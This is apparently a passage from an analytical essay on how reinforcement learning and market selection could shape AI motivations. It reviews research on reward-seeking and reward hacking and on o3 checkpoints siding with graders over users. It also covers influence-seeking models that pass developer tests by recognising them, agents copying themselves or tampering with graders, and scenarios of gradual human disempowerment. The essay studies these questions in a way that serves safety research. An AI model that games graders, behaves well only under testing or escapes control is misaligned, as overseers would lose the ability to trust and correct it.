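*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some simple forms of RL follow the replicator equation from evolutionary theory. In that equation, a type's log-odds rise at a rate that depends only on its advantage. The Beam equation multiplies this rate by π(1 − π), because a grader can only reward a behaviour that appears among the attempts. This makes rare behaviours spread very slowly. Compared with a behaviour that starts in 10% of attempts, one with the same advantage takes about 8 times as long to reach half of them if it starts in 1%, and about 76 times as long if it starts in 0.1%.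 Under the replicator equation, starting in 1% rather than 10% would only about double the time.

The report found that the model's behaviour before RL was a useful guide to its behaviour afterwards, but that some behaviours became much more or less common. Predictions were more accurate when they combined a behaviour's starting share with its advantage. This is evidence against both the view that RL hardly changes a model's character and the view that it produces whatever scores best.

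*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested what happens when the better action is rare. Models played a game in which a familiar key usually worked, but switching to a hammer was sometimes better. When one in 23 of the decisions the models had first learned from was a switch to the hammer, models learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts, and RL closed 83% of the gap to the best possible play. When the switch was rarer, RL strengthened the preference for the key.

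A model's initial habits can also spread during training when they don't affect its score. Suppose a model can complete a coding task in a cheerful or a distressed tone, with equal reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes simulations in which a model's initial tendency can become more pronounced as it learns. The tone brings no advantage, so strictly this is not selection for it. The result is closer to that of Borel's coin-tossing game, where the last pairs differed from the rest only in their luck.

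Mallen and Shlegeris include such starting tendencies in their model as "implicit priors", and compare selection to evidence that updates them. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating the grader, shows why this matters. They think many current models finish RL without some hacks that would have paid, because the models never tried them. Several other considerations could affect which motivation training finds:

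- Schemers can have countless different long-term goals, so there are many more ways to be a schemer than to be a reward-seeker.
- A reward-seeker saves time, because it does not have to work out why reward would serve some further goal.
- Narrow habits are faster still, but a model needs a lot of them to cover every task.
- A schemer that does nothing but earn reward during training may lose its other aims through disuse and end up as a reward-seeker.

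These effects point in different directions, and nobody has measured their relative strength in a large model, so it is hard to judge in general whether pretraining matters more than selection. The claim that it does is most convincing for behaviours that a model almost never tries, and least convincing for common behaviours with a large and lasting advantage.

### A toy model of varied training

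*Physics of RL* (2026), an essay from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, examines when RL would make reward-seeking the usual way a model gets its scores. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reward-seeking and those that rely on a local skill, such as a trick for one kind of puzzle. Each kind of attempt has its own success rate. The more successful kind becomes more common, as in replicator dynamics, but the model also gets better at whichever kind it practises more. With enough practice, either can reach a perfect score.

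With a single training environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local skill in two ways. It may work better at the start, as long as the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or it may start out equally effective and improve faster. Otherwise the local skill wins, and the model ends up scoring high without seeking reward.

Adding environments changes this if reward-seeking transfers between them more easily than local skills do. For example, predicting what the grader will check may help with both sorting lists and writing essays, while a trick for sorting lists is little help with essays. Suppose that practice in one environment adds 20% as much reward-seeking skill in every other environment as it does in its own, but only 1% as much local skill, and that the model starts out seeking reward in 10% of its attempts. The table shows the skill the model gains in each environment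 in one round of practice, where 1 is the gain from spending a full round on a single skill in a single environment.

| Number of environments | Gain in reward-seeking skill | Gain in local skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| 500 | 10.08 | 5.39 |

Local skill improves faster than reward-seeking until there are 74 environments. After that, reward-seeking improves faster, although it still accounts for only a tenth of the attempts. If the developer divides a fixed amount of computation between the environments, both gains shrink in the same proportion, so the switch still happens at 74.

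In the essay's own simulations, the shares and skills changed together. When reward-seeking had an advantage at the start, making it rarer raised the number of environments it needed to win, but it could still win with enough variety. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the required number of environments by about the same factor. The result also held when some environments resembled each other more than others, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

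Some evidence suggests that RL can transfer strongly. In one run of the key-and-hammer game, the model never tried the hammer under one rule during RL, yet its chance of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. But the model was choosing between two actions, and the result does not show that reasoning about graders transfers better than ordinary skill.

That assumption is the weakest part of the argument. A commenter on the essay pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well, and it has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Varied training should favour anything useful across many tasks, including careful reasoning and perhaps honesty. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that using RL on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits improved results on dozens of measures of good behaviour, including in areas the training didn't cover. Reward-seeking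 has an advantage over such traits only where the grader rewards something other than good work, or where guessing what the grader checks is easier than doing the task.

A model may also learn to behave differently in each environment. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that mixed training can produce general strategies, separate policies for separate situations, or a series of strategies that each replace the last. The outcome depends partly on how easily the model can tell the environments apart. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model trained by Anthropic researchers that pursued reward hacks when coding but behaved well in ordinary chat. If a model can sort its training environments into a few recognisable types, their variety may therefore encourage reward-seeking less than their number suggests.

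### Measuring which traits training selects

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a version of the Price equation that can describe this process, with a model's possible answers as the population. Each answer has a trait score, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. A training step multiplies each answer's probability by some factor, and the change in the average trait equals the covariance between the factor and the trait, which measures how much the two vary together. The equation's second sum, which covers changes in the trait scores themselves, is zero for any trait that can be judged from the answer alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model gives it.

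Suppose a model mentions the grader in 20% of its answers to a question. Answers that mention it succeed 60% of the time and the others succeed 50% of the time, so 52% of all answers succeed. One training step makes each successful answer 12% more likely and each failed one 13% less likely. The share of answers that mention the grader rises to 0.2 × (0.6 × 1.12 + 0.4 × 0.87), or 20.4%. This rise of 0.004 equals the covariance between mentioning the grader and the factor by which the training step multiplies an answer's probability.

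If training only repeated this step on the same set of answers, the share would level off at 12/52, or about 23%, because every remaining answer would succeed and mentioning the grader would bring no further advantage. Hodgson and Knudsen described this limit for subset selection. A trait can spread further only if it keeps helping on new questions or if training strengthens the computation behind many answers at once, and both are normal in language models.

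Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. A trait that the reward ignored became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run.

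After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The covariances closely tracked this change. The researchers call such a trait a hitchhiker because the reward did not explicitly target it. But on a four-option question, a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess, so following it may well have raised scores. The term covers both traits that cause success and traits that merely accompany it. These need different remedies, because a better grader might remove the first kind but leave the second.

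The equation also holds for any change in a model's answers, including one that comes from imitating new examples. A close match between the covariance and the measured change confirms that researchers have estimated the probabilities well, but it does not show what made the trait spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal, and to help developers remove the cause of a bad trait instead of its symptoms. The team verified the framework on several RL set-ups and models.

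The example above shows why the source of a pressure matters. Suppose that mentioning the grader helps on half of the training questions and makes no difference on the rest. The average share then rises by 0.2 points in the first step instead of 0.4, and all of the pressure comes from the questions where mentioning the grader helps. A developer could remove the pressure by repairing the grader for those questions, whereas adding more of the other questions would only dilute it.

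Developers may not notice such a trait unless they look for it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments in which models learned shortcuts such as overstating their certainty or behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, the ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut spread.

### How later stages of o3 responded to the grader

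When the grader rewards the behaviour that developers intend, a reward-seeker acts the same as a model that wants to do what its developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. If the first copy then favours finishing the task over honesty more than the second does, beliefs about the grader must be affecting their behaviour.

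The researchers put the preferences into training documents because a capable model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt, or recognise it as a test. They applied the method to checkpoints, or saved versions, from an RL run that OpenAI used to improve its o3 model's abilities. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not describe the public version of o3.

In one test, a model had promised to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

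| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did not make it much less honest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty had a much larger effect. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much less common than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

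Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 evaluations on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the average gap changed comparatively little. If the shift toward the grader came only from more capable models absorbing the documents better, sensitivity to the other authorities should have risen too.

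The method also detected a model that researchers had trained to cheat. After training on reward hacks, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 before. This result supports the test but doesn't explain why o3 changed during ordinary RL. Nobody has shown which of o3's training tasks favoured the grader, or whether the variety of those tasks caused the change.

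The results do not show that o3 wanted influence, because the study's definition of reward-seeking includes both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses it to protect some other goal. Not every future model would be as easy to test, either. Højmark and colleagues found that gpt-5.5 sometimes treated the conflict between user and grader as a test, and chose the user's preference for that reason.

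### The attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, done as a project for a course on AI safety. The effect did not appear. The research institute Ai2 released Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints along with the finished model (Ai2, *Olmo 3*). The two studies used the same basic method but differed in several ways.

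| | o3 study | Olmo 3 study |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A team from Apollo Research and OpenAI | One course participant |
| Checkpoints | Several stages of one RL run | Before and after RL |
| Other training | No safety training | Training on example answers and on preferences between answers |
| Who can check it | People with access to OpenAI's checkpoints | Anyone, since the model, code and results are public |
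| Result | Later stages sided more with the grader | No such effect |

The Olmo result is good evidence that RL does not always produce reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence against the o3 result, because o3 is a more capable model that probably went through much more RL on a wider range of tasks. In the toy model, reward-seeking can stay rare in a shorter or more uniform run even if it would become dominant in a longer and more varied one. But short or uniform training could explain almost any negative result, so this explanation needs its own test. Researchers could train copies of Olmo with the same amount of RL, spread over few or many kinds of task, and repeat the experiment on each copy.

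RL does seem to change how a relative of this model thinks about its situation. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compared a large version of Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1, which differs only in having had about three more weeks of RL. The later model wrote about twice as often that it might be in an evaluation. Noticing a test is one of the things a model needs to do to seek reward, but it can notice one without caring about the result.

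### Whether reflection matters more

The editor who recommended Mallen and Shlegeris's essay to readers of the online forum LessWrong objected that it leaves out reflection, which the editor expected to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AIs. A model that reasons for a long time about its values could reach a conclusion that no training step rewarded. Its past scores would then be a poor guide to its later behavior.

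Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how this could happen. A reward-seeker working where there is no reward to seek might reflect on what else to pursue. If one copy adopts an ambitious goal, it might pass the goal to other copies through shared memory. The goal would arise by reflection or chance and then spread by copying, much as ideas spread between the agents in the previous section.

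This is a reasonable objection to using training scores to predict the behaviour of much more capable systems. It is weaker for current ones, which developers retrain and replace often, and nobody has shown that reflection regularly overturns what training produced. Selection may also affect how a model reflects, since RL rewards some ways of reasoning more than others. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their graph will predict little if each change to a model depends heavily on earlier ones, as when an early penalty stops it from ever trying a hack again. They also expect the graph to fail if future AIs deliberately shape their successors' motivations in fine detail.

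### From habits to the pursuit of influence

RL is most likely to leave a model with narrow habits when the training tasks are few or easy to tell apart, when what the grader rewards is hard to guess, and when the model rarely reasons about graders to begin with. Reward-seeking is more likely under the opposite conditions, and developers can influence all of them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that a reward function can only evaluate the motivations a model tries, so developers could encourage better ones before RL begins.

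Training scores cannot favour an influence-seeking model over an equally skilled reward-seeker, because both do whatever scores best. That takes a process that treats the two differently, such as developers' own tests. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models, of which 60 have the intended motivation, 30 are reward-seekers and 10 are influence-seekers. Its tests reject 80% of the reward-seekers and, by mistake, 5% of the models with the intended motivation. They reject only 10% of the influence-seekers, because those models behave well when they suspect a test.

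| Motivation | Before testing | After testing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 60 | 57 |
| Reward-seeking | 30 | 6 |
| Influence-seeking | 10 | 9 |

Testing has cut the share of models with a bad motivation from 40% to about 21%, so it was well worth doing. But influence-seekers have gone from 25% of the bad models to 60%, which nobody in the company wanted. Their share rose because the tests removed other bad models that were easier to catch, not because testing gave any model a new desire.

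The result depends on some candidates seeking influence and being good at recognising tests. If no candidates seek influence, or those that do are bad at recognising tests, the tests favour the intended motivation. Training candidates until they pass is riskier than rejecting those that fail, because it may teach them to recognise tests.

An honest test would not detect the nine influence-seekers, because they refuse the harmful offer just as a well-behaved model does. To detect them, developers would need evidence from the model's internal computation, which a pattern may be less able to disguise than its behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that such methods could make unintended motivations less likely, but warn that the methods may not yet be reliable enough for selecting between motivations during training.

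## Whether blind selection alone could give AI catastrophic influence

Selection also acts on AI outside training, because companies, governments and users copy some systems and abandon others. Several writers have argued that this could end in catastrophe, usually meaning that people permanently lose control of their future. Their arguments combine three claims, which need different evidence:

- Selection gives influence to AI systems that do not want it.
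- Selection produces AI systems that do want influence.
- Selection among firms and states hands decisions to AI, whatever the systems want.

If an obedient model came to run most of a country's hospitals, that would fit the claim about firms and states, but it would not show that selection produces ambition. Much of the debate is about whether the selection is blind. Selection is blind when whatever does the selecting has no plan for the population, as when a wolverine catches slow reindeer, but not when a farmer breeds only from the calmest bulls.

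### Hendrycks on competition between AI systems

The best-known argument is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

The first premise depends on competition. In his scenario, a firm lets AI produce its advertisements and checks the results. After a year without mistakes, it drops the checks to save money. Later it replaces detailed instructions with a general request for a new campaign, and gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse lose business. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because others will build less careful systems that outcompete the careful one.

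Hendrycks then argued that AI meets three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. AI agents vary, since a bank and an army want different ones. New agents resemble old ones, because developers reuse code and data or imitate their rivals. And some agents spread more than others. AI products plainly meet all three. Selection could also become very fast, since systems that modify themselves might pass through several generations in minutes.

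By "selfish" he meant behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody unemployed often counts. So does a system so entangled in daily operations that its owners put off removing it. He also compared an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law is advantageous.

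This definition is broad enough to cover both a payroll program that nobody dares to switch off and the agents Hendrycks predicted, which would purposefully manipulate their overseers. The payroll program wouldn't resist being switched off, so it is no evidence for such agents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, repeats the argument and describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at people's expense. Selection would favour these traits only if they spread better than traits that expand an AI's influence by serving people well, which Hendrycks's critics doubt.

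### AI development as breeding

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accepted that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but pointed out that dog breeding does too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet most breeds are meek, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The conditions don't specify who selects, so meeting them isn't enough to show that selection will favor selfishness.

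Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks used a minimal definition of natural selection to show that AI is subject to it, and then drew conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Hendrycks had explained in an appendix that he ignored the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich replied, I think rightly, that the difference is crucial when the question is which traits will spread.

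They did not claim that bred AI is safe. An army may breed systems for lethality, as people have bred dogs to fight. But *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, added that no state wants weapons that turn on their makers, so even an arms race gives little reason to select for disobedience.

Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree, and AI development would become more Darwinian if people lost control over which systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral, after domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates, and they agree with Hendrycks that it would be very dangerous. AI systems would have to copy themselves without supervision, pass on small variations, and compete for computing power over many generations. At present, designers make large changes on purpose, companies borrow from each other, and people decide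 what to release.

Market competition does not necessarily make products dangerous either. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. This example is less reassuring for AI, because everybody hears about a plane crash, but a buyer may never learn that an AI system gave bad advice. Boudry and Friederich acknowledged that AI is more opaque than aircraft, but replied that breeders managed for millennia without knowing about DNA.

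They also considered AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders. They thought this objection was close to circular, because a system has no reason to hide selfishness unless it is already selfish. That is true if selection has to create the selfishness, but reinforcement learning might produce a few influence-seeking models for other reasons. Developers' tests could then raise their share among the bad models that remain.

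### A simulated market that made AI worse at its job

Breeders also get traits they never selected for. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed this with groups of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task.

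Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, it also paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. At the start, the average agent wrote 309 tokens per question, so it lost 209 units a round and at that rate would go bankrupt in the fifth.

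| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pay for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Agents pay a fine of 500 for a wrong answer | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The first market did not reward accuracy, but the model gets sums right only when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. By the end, prompts in this market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. Under random replacement, the changes could be due to chance, but they went in the opposite direction, so the rewording alone did not cause the collapse.

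No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have been strategising, which makes this a very clear case of selection without intention. But the agents that took over gained no power over anybody, and they prospered only because wrong answers earned full price. The danger is in work that buyers can't or don't check. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most AI systems do face some cost or limit on tokens.

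### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from a string of verbal arguments. Cowen asked why Hendrycks hadn't built a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. He wanted the model to include that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and that they can reward an AI for good work, as an employer does with a contract. Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen asked how well tested a model should be before a prominent researcher announces such a figure.

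The request was fair, because a verbal argument can't show which of several opposing pressures will be strongest. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, have since built a model with both of Cowen's ingredients. In it, each copy of an AI system either uses a fraction c of its resources to help people or uses all of them to make more copies. In each generation, a shock such as a failure of shared hardware hits every copy in a lineage at once with probability p. People then restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The lineage can also restore itself, with a capacity h measured relative to what people can provide.

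If people give help only after shocks, selection favours a lineage in which the share of copies that act helpfully is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. Helping is a form of insurance. It slows a lineage's growth in ordinary times but means that people rescue more of it after a shock. In the table, shocks occur in 2% of generations and helping costs 4% of a copy's resources.

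| How accurately people direct their help (s) | AI's own capacity to recover (h) | Helpful share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 75% | 0 | 1% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 13% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0% |

So AI that depends completely on people can still evolve to do almost nothing for them if they can't tell which systems are helping. Even accurate judgement won't prevent this once the systems can recover by themselves.

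Rewards in ordinary times change the result a lot. Suppose people give an extra reward, worth a fraction B of a copy's normal output, with the same accuracy s. Selection then favours full helpfulness if (2s − 1)B is at least c. With c at 4%, a reward of 5% is enough at 90% accuracy, but 20% is needed at 60% accuracy. This supports Cowen's intuition that customers who pay for what pleases them can shape AI, as long as what pleases them is good for them.

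The model also suggests that people may stop judging AI systems, because judging takes effort and everybody shares the benefit, so those who leave the work to others do better. If the judging is imperfect, heavy penalties may favour systems that evade control or only appear to comply. Selection may also favour too little help for people to survive alongside a growing AI population. But Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI activity harms people, and nobody has measured most of the quantities in the formula. The model identifies what the outcome depends on, but it does not give a probability of doom, whether 80% or any other.

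### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

In the spring of 2026, the evolutionary virologist Müller, the AI researcher Steels and the theoretical biologist Szathmáry revived the argument in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment, and warned that AI might move from the first to the second. In May, Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* restated his case against their view.

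One of their objections to the breeding comparison was that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose weights are public, and hobbyists, advertisers and criminals all select for different things. Boudry replied that having many breeders is not the same as having none. Thousands of farmers produced the medieval crop varieties without a central programme, and their differing aims made the crops less likely to end up all alike. If criminals breed an AI for fraud, the harm comes from the criminals' aims.

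Müller and colleagues also argued that breeding AI for intelligence might make it harder to control, unlike breeding cows for milk. Boudry answered that chess programs play far better than humans and are still perfectly easy to control. This is his weakest reply, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent can write code, send messages and use other people's computers.

The two sides also disagreed about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code and keep the successful versions. Müller and colleagues saw it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry pointed out that the agents' success depends on benchmarks that people chose, so the process is still selective breeding.

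In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They added that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that host them. They did not attribute this copying to evolution, but it removes one obstacle to AI going feral. Lo and Zhao cite a related incident, an evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, which looks more like planning than blind selection.

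In his next answer, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argued that language models only appear to deceive. A moth's false eyespots count as deception because moths that fooled predators left more offspring, but he wrote that nothing about a deployed model's future depends on whether it deceives anyone. This goes too far, because a model that fools its grader during training becomes more likely to do so again. Feedback from deployment can also enter training, as when OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT's users, though people control this process.

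Both sides would ban the release of self-copying agents. If some escaped anyway, Boudry expects an arms race like the one with computer viruses, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That is true, but an epidemic can be a catastrophe without killing everybody. Imperfect attempts to remove the escaped agents would also favour those that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

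Regulators would also need a way to tell when breeding is turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed assessing the whole system around a model, because the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to enforce without measurable thresholds.

### Parasites in Tierra and copiers from random code

Software can produce parasites that nobody designed. Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray wrote a short program that copied itself, and released it into Tierra, a simulated computer where programs competed for memory and processing time. Copying errors introduced variation. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the programs diversified and some became parasites or entered into symbiosis. The first parasites had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. This made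 them much shorter than Ray's program, so they copied faster. Some hosts then evolved resistance.

Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) showed in *Computational Life* that nobody has to write one. They filled a simulated environment with short random programs, none of which could copy itself. In one version, the computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result, and split it again, so each program could overwrite part of the other. Nothing in the environment rewarded copying, but self-copying programs tended to arise, and more complex behaviour followed. Self-copying programs appeared even without background mutations, because the programs changed one another.

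Together these experiments show that copying and exploitation can arise without any intention, and without a programmer planning for them. They are much weaker evidence of how soon this might happen to deployed AI. The programs are tiny, the environment runs whatever code it contains, and copying takes almost no resources. A large language model needs many gigabytes of storage and expensive chips, which somebody has to pay for. Random changes to its weights are also very unlikely to produce a better model.

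Text that AI agents pass to one another is a closer match, since it is short and easy to copy and vary. Papadopoulos and colleagues needed deliberate effort to produce ideas that spread from agent to agent, and a brief warning stopped most of them, whereas parasites arose in Tierra without such effort. But switching off one computer could end Tierra, and it would not remove text that had reached thousands of machines.

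### The production web

In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how people might lose control even if no AI system is trying to take it. In his scenario, companies adopt software that advises managers, and then let it manage staff directly. Firms that are quick to automate outcompete those that are not. Other tools automate engineering and production, until some companies can run with almost no people.

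These companies trade mostly with one another, in what Critch called a production web. Their dealings become too fast and complicated for people to follow. Governments hesitate to interfere because the companies supply so much of what people use. People eventually realise that the web is working towards goals that do not include humanity's long-term survival, but by then they depend on it and can't shut it down. The web then uses up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

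Company owners can ask obedient AI systems what is going on and order them to stop, but competition may discourage them from giving that order. An owner who slows down alone loses business to those who don't, so each may prefer to continue even if all of them would rather stop together. This pressure has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were losing a simplified race turned to unsafe choices, though such choices became less common when the players themselves faced the highest risk. Similarly, in the game-theoretic model in *Trust or Check?* (2026), weak enforcement lets unsafe developers persist or even dominate, while stronger penalties make safe development more attractive.

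Pure market selection would also produce this outcome slowly. Suppose fully automated firms start with 1% of an economy and grow 5% a year faster than the rest. If no firm changes its methods, the automated firms would take about 94 years to reach half of the economy. The textile firms near Mumbai show that companies can survive for years without adopting profitable practices. The change could happen much faster if managers see automated firms succeeding and copy them, as in the second half of Alchian's argument. So for a production web to form quickly, managers must make many deliberate decisions, although none of them needs to want the result.

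Other kinds of foresight could prevent it. Governments have broken up companies, banned products and taken over utilities, and they could require a person to approve certain decisions. Critch's scenario happens only if they wait until such measures would do too much harm.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a reason why governments might wait. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers, officials, soldiers and a population that mostly consents to its rule. A company needs workers and customers. People can therefore strike, refuse to serve, move away or stop buying, and institutions that treat them too badly suffer for it.

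If AI does the work, this dependence weakens. Suppose a government raises 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages and spending, and the rest from company profits. If most production becomes automated and the share from profits rises to 90%, its budget will depend more on satisfying AI companies than on satisfying voters. Automated policing and defence would also reduce its need for public consent. People might still vote, but they would have less to bargain with if officials ignored the result.

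When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that favour further automation, and AI-written media can make the change seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence this way without any single transformative advance in AI and without hostile systems, and that preventing it would take research, regulation and international coordination.

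Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. Many of their governments need little tax money from their citizens and largely ignore them. Norway, which built strong democratic institutions before it found oil, is an exception. Laws and habits can therefore last even after a state loses some of the dependence on its citizens that supported them. But Norway still needs its people to run its hospitals and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state hardly needed its people at all.

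*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and other gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose power. That assumption needs defending, because mass unemployment or a collapse in tax revenue could bring strikes, new governments or financial crises, any of which might interrupt the progress. People would also still have most of their bargaining power in the early stages, when they could use it to secure lasting rights. The scenario is more convincing if each step looks beneficial, or if the harm falls on groups that already have little power.

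Selection is only part of this mechanism. States rarely disappear, so selection would take far too long to replace cautious states with automated ones. Most of the change would happen inside existing institutions, as officials and managers decide to automate one task after another. Competition matters because it puts those who refuse at a disadvantage. Lo and Zhao model a similar idea, in which AI stops helping people as it becomes less dependent on them.

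### Where selection needs help from foresight

The arguments draw on quite different settings, and results from one do not automatically carry over to another.

| Setting | How variants arise and pass on their traits | Length of a round | Who selects | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in Tierra | Copying errors, inherited by later copies | Very short | Nobody | Whoever runs the computer |
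| Commercial AI models | Design changes, passed on through code, data and imitation | Months | Developers, customers and regulators | Developers and governments |
| Firms and states that automate | New practices, passed on mainly by imitation | Years | Customers, rivals and voters | Governments, while they can do without the AI |
| Self-copying agents that have escaped | Changes to prompts, code or weights, inherited by later copies | Possibly hours | Nobody, unless the agents plan their own changes | Security teams and owners of computers, perhaps never completely |

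Blind selection is enough to give some influence to AI that is not trying to gain it. Suppose half of an organisation's AI systems are easy to replace and have a 20% chance of removal each year, while the other half are deeply embedded and have a 5% chance. After ten years, about 85% of the surviving systems are deeply embedded, although nobody favoured them and no system resisted removal. But this process only sorts the systems that were there at the start. It does not make any of them more entrenched or put them in charge of anything. For such a system to cause a catastrophe, people must have given it control over something vital, such as a power grid or a nuclear arsenal.

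Blind selection could also create AI that wants influence, but this would require self-copying systems, inherited variation and a great many rounds of selection. People would have to release such systems, or the systems would have to escape, and in either case they would have to survive every attempt to remove them. Reinforcement learning is a more likely source of ambition in the near future, but developers choose both the tasks and the scores. In the scenarios where firms and states hand over decisions to AI, people choose each step until the late stages, when they can no longer refuse.

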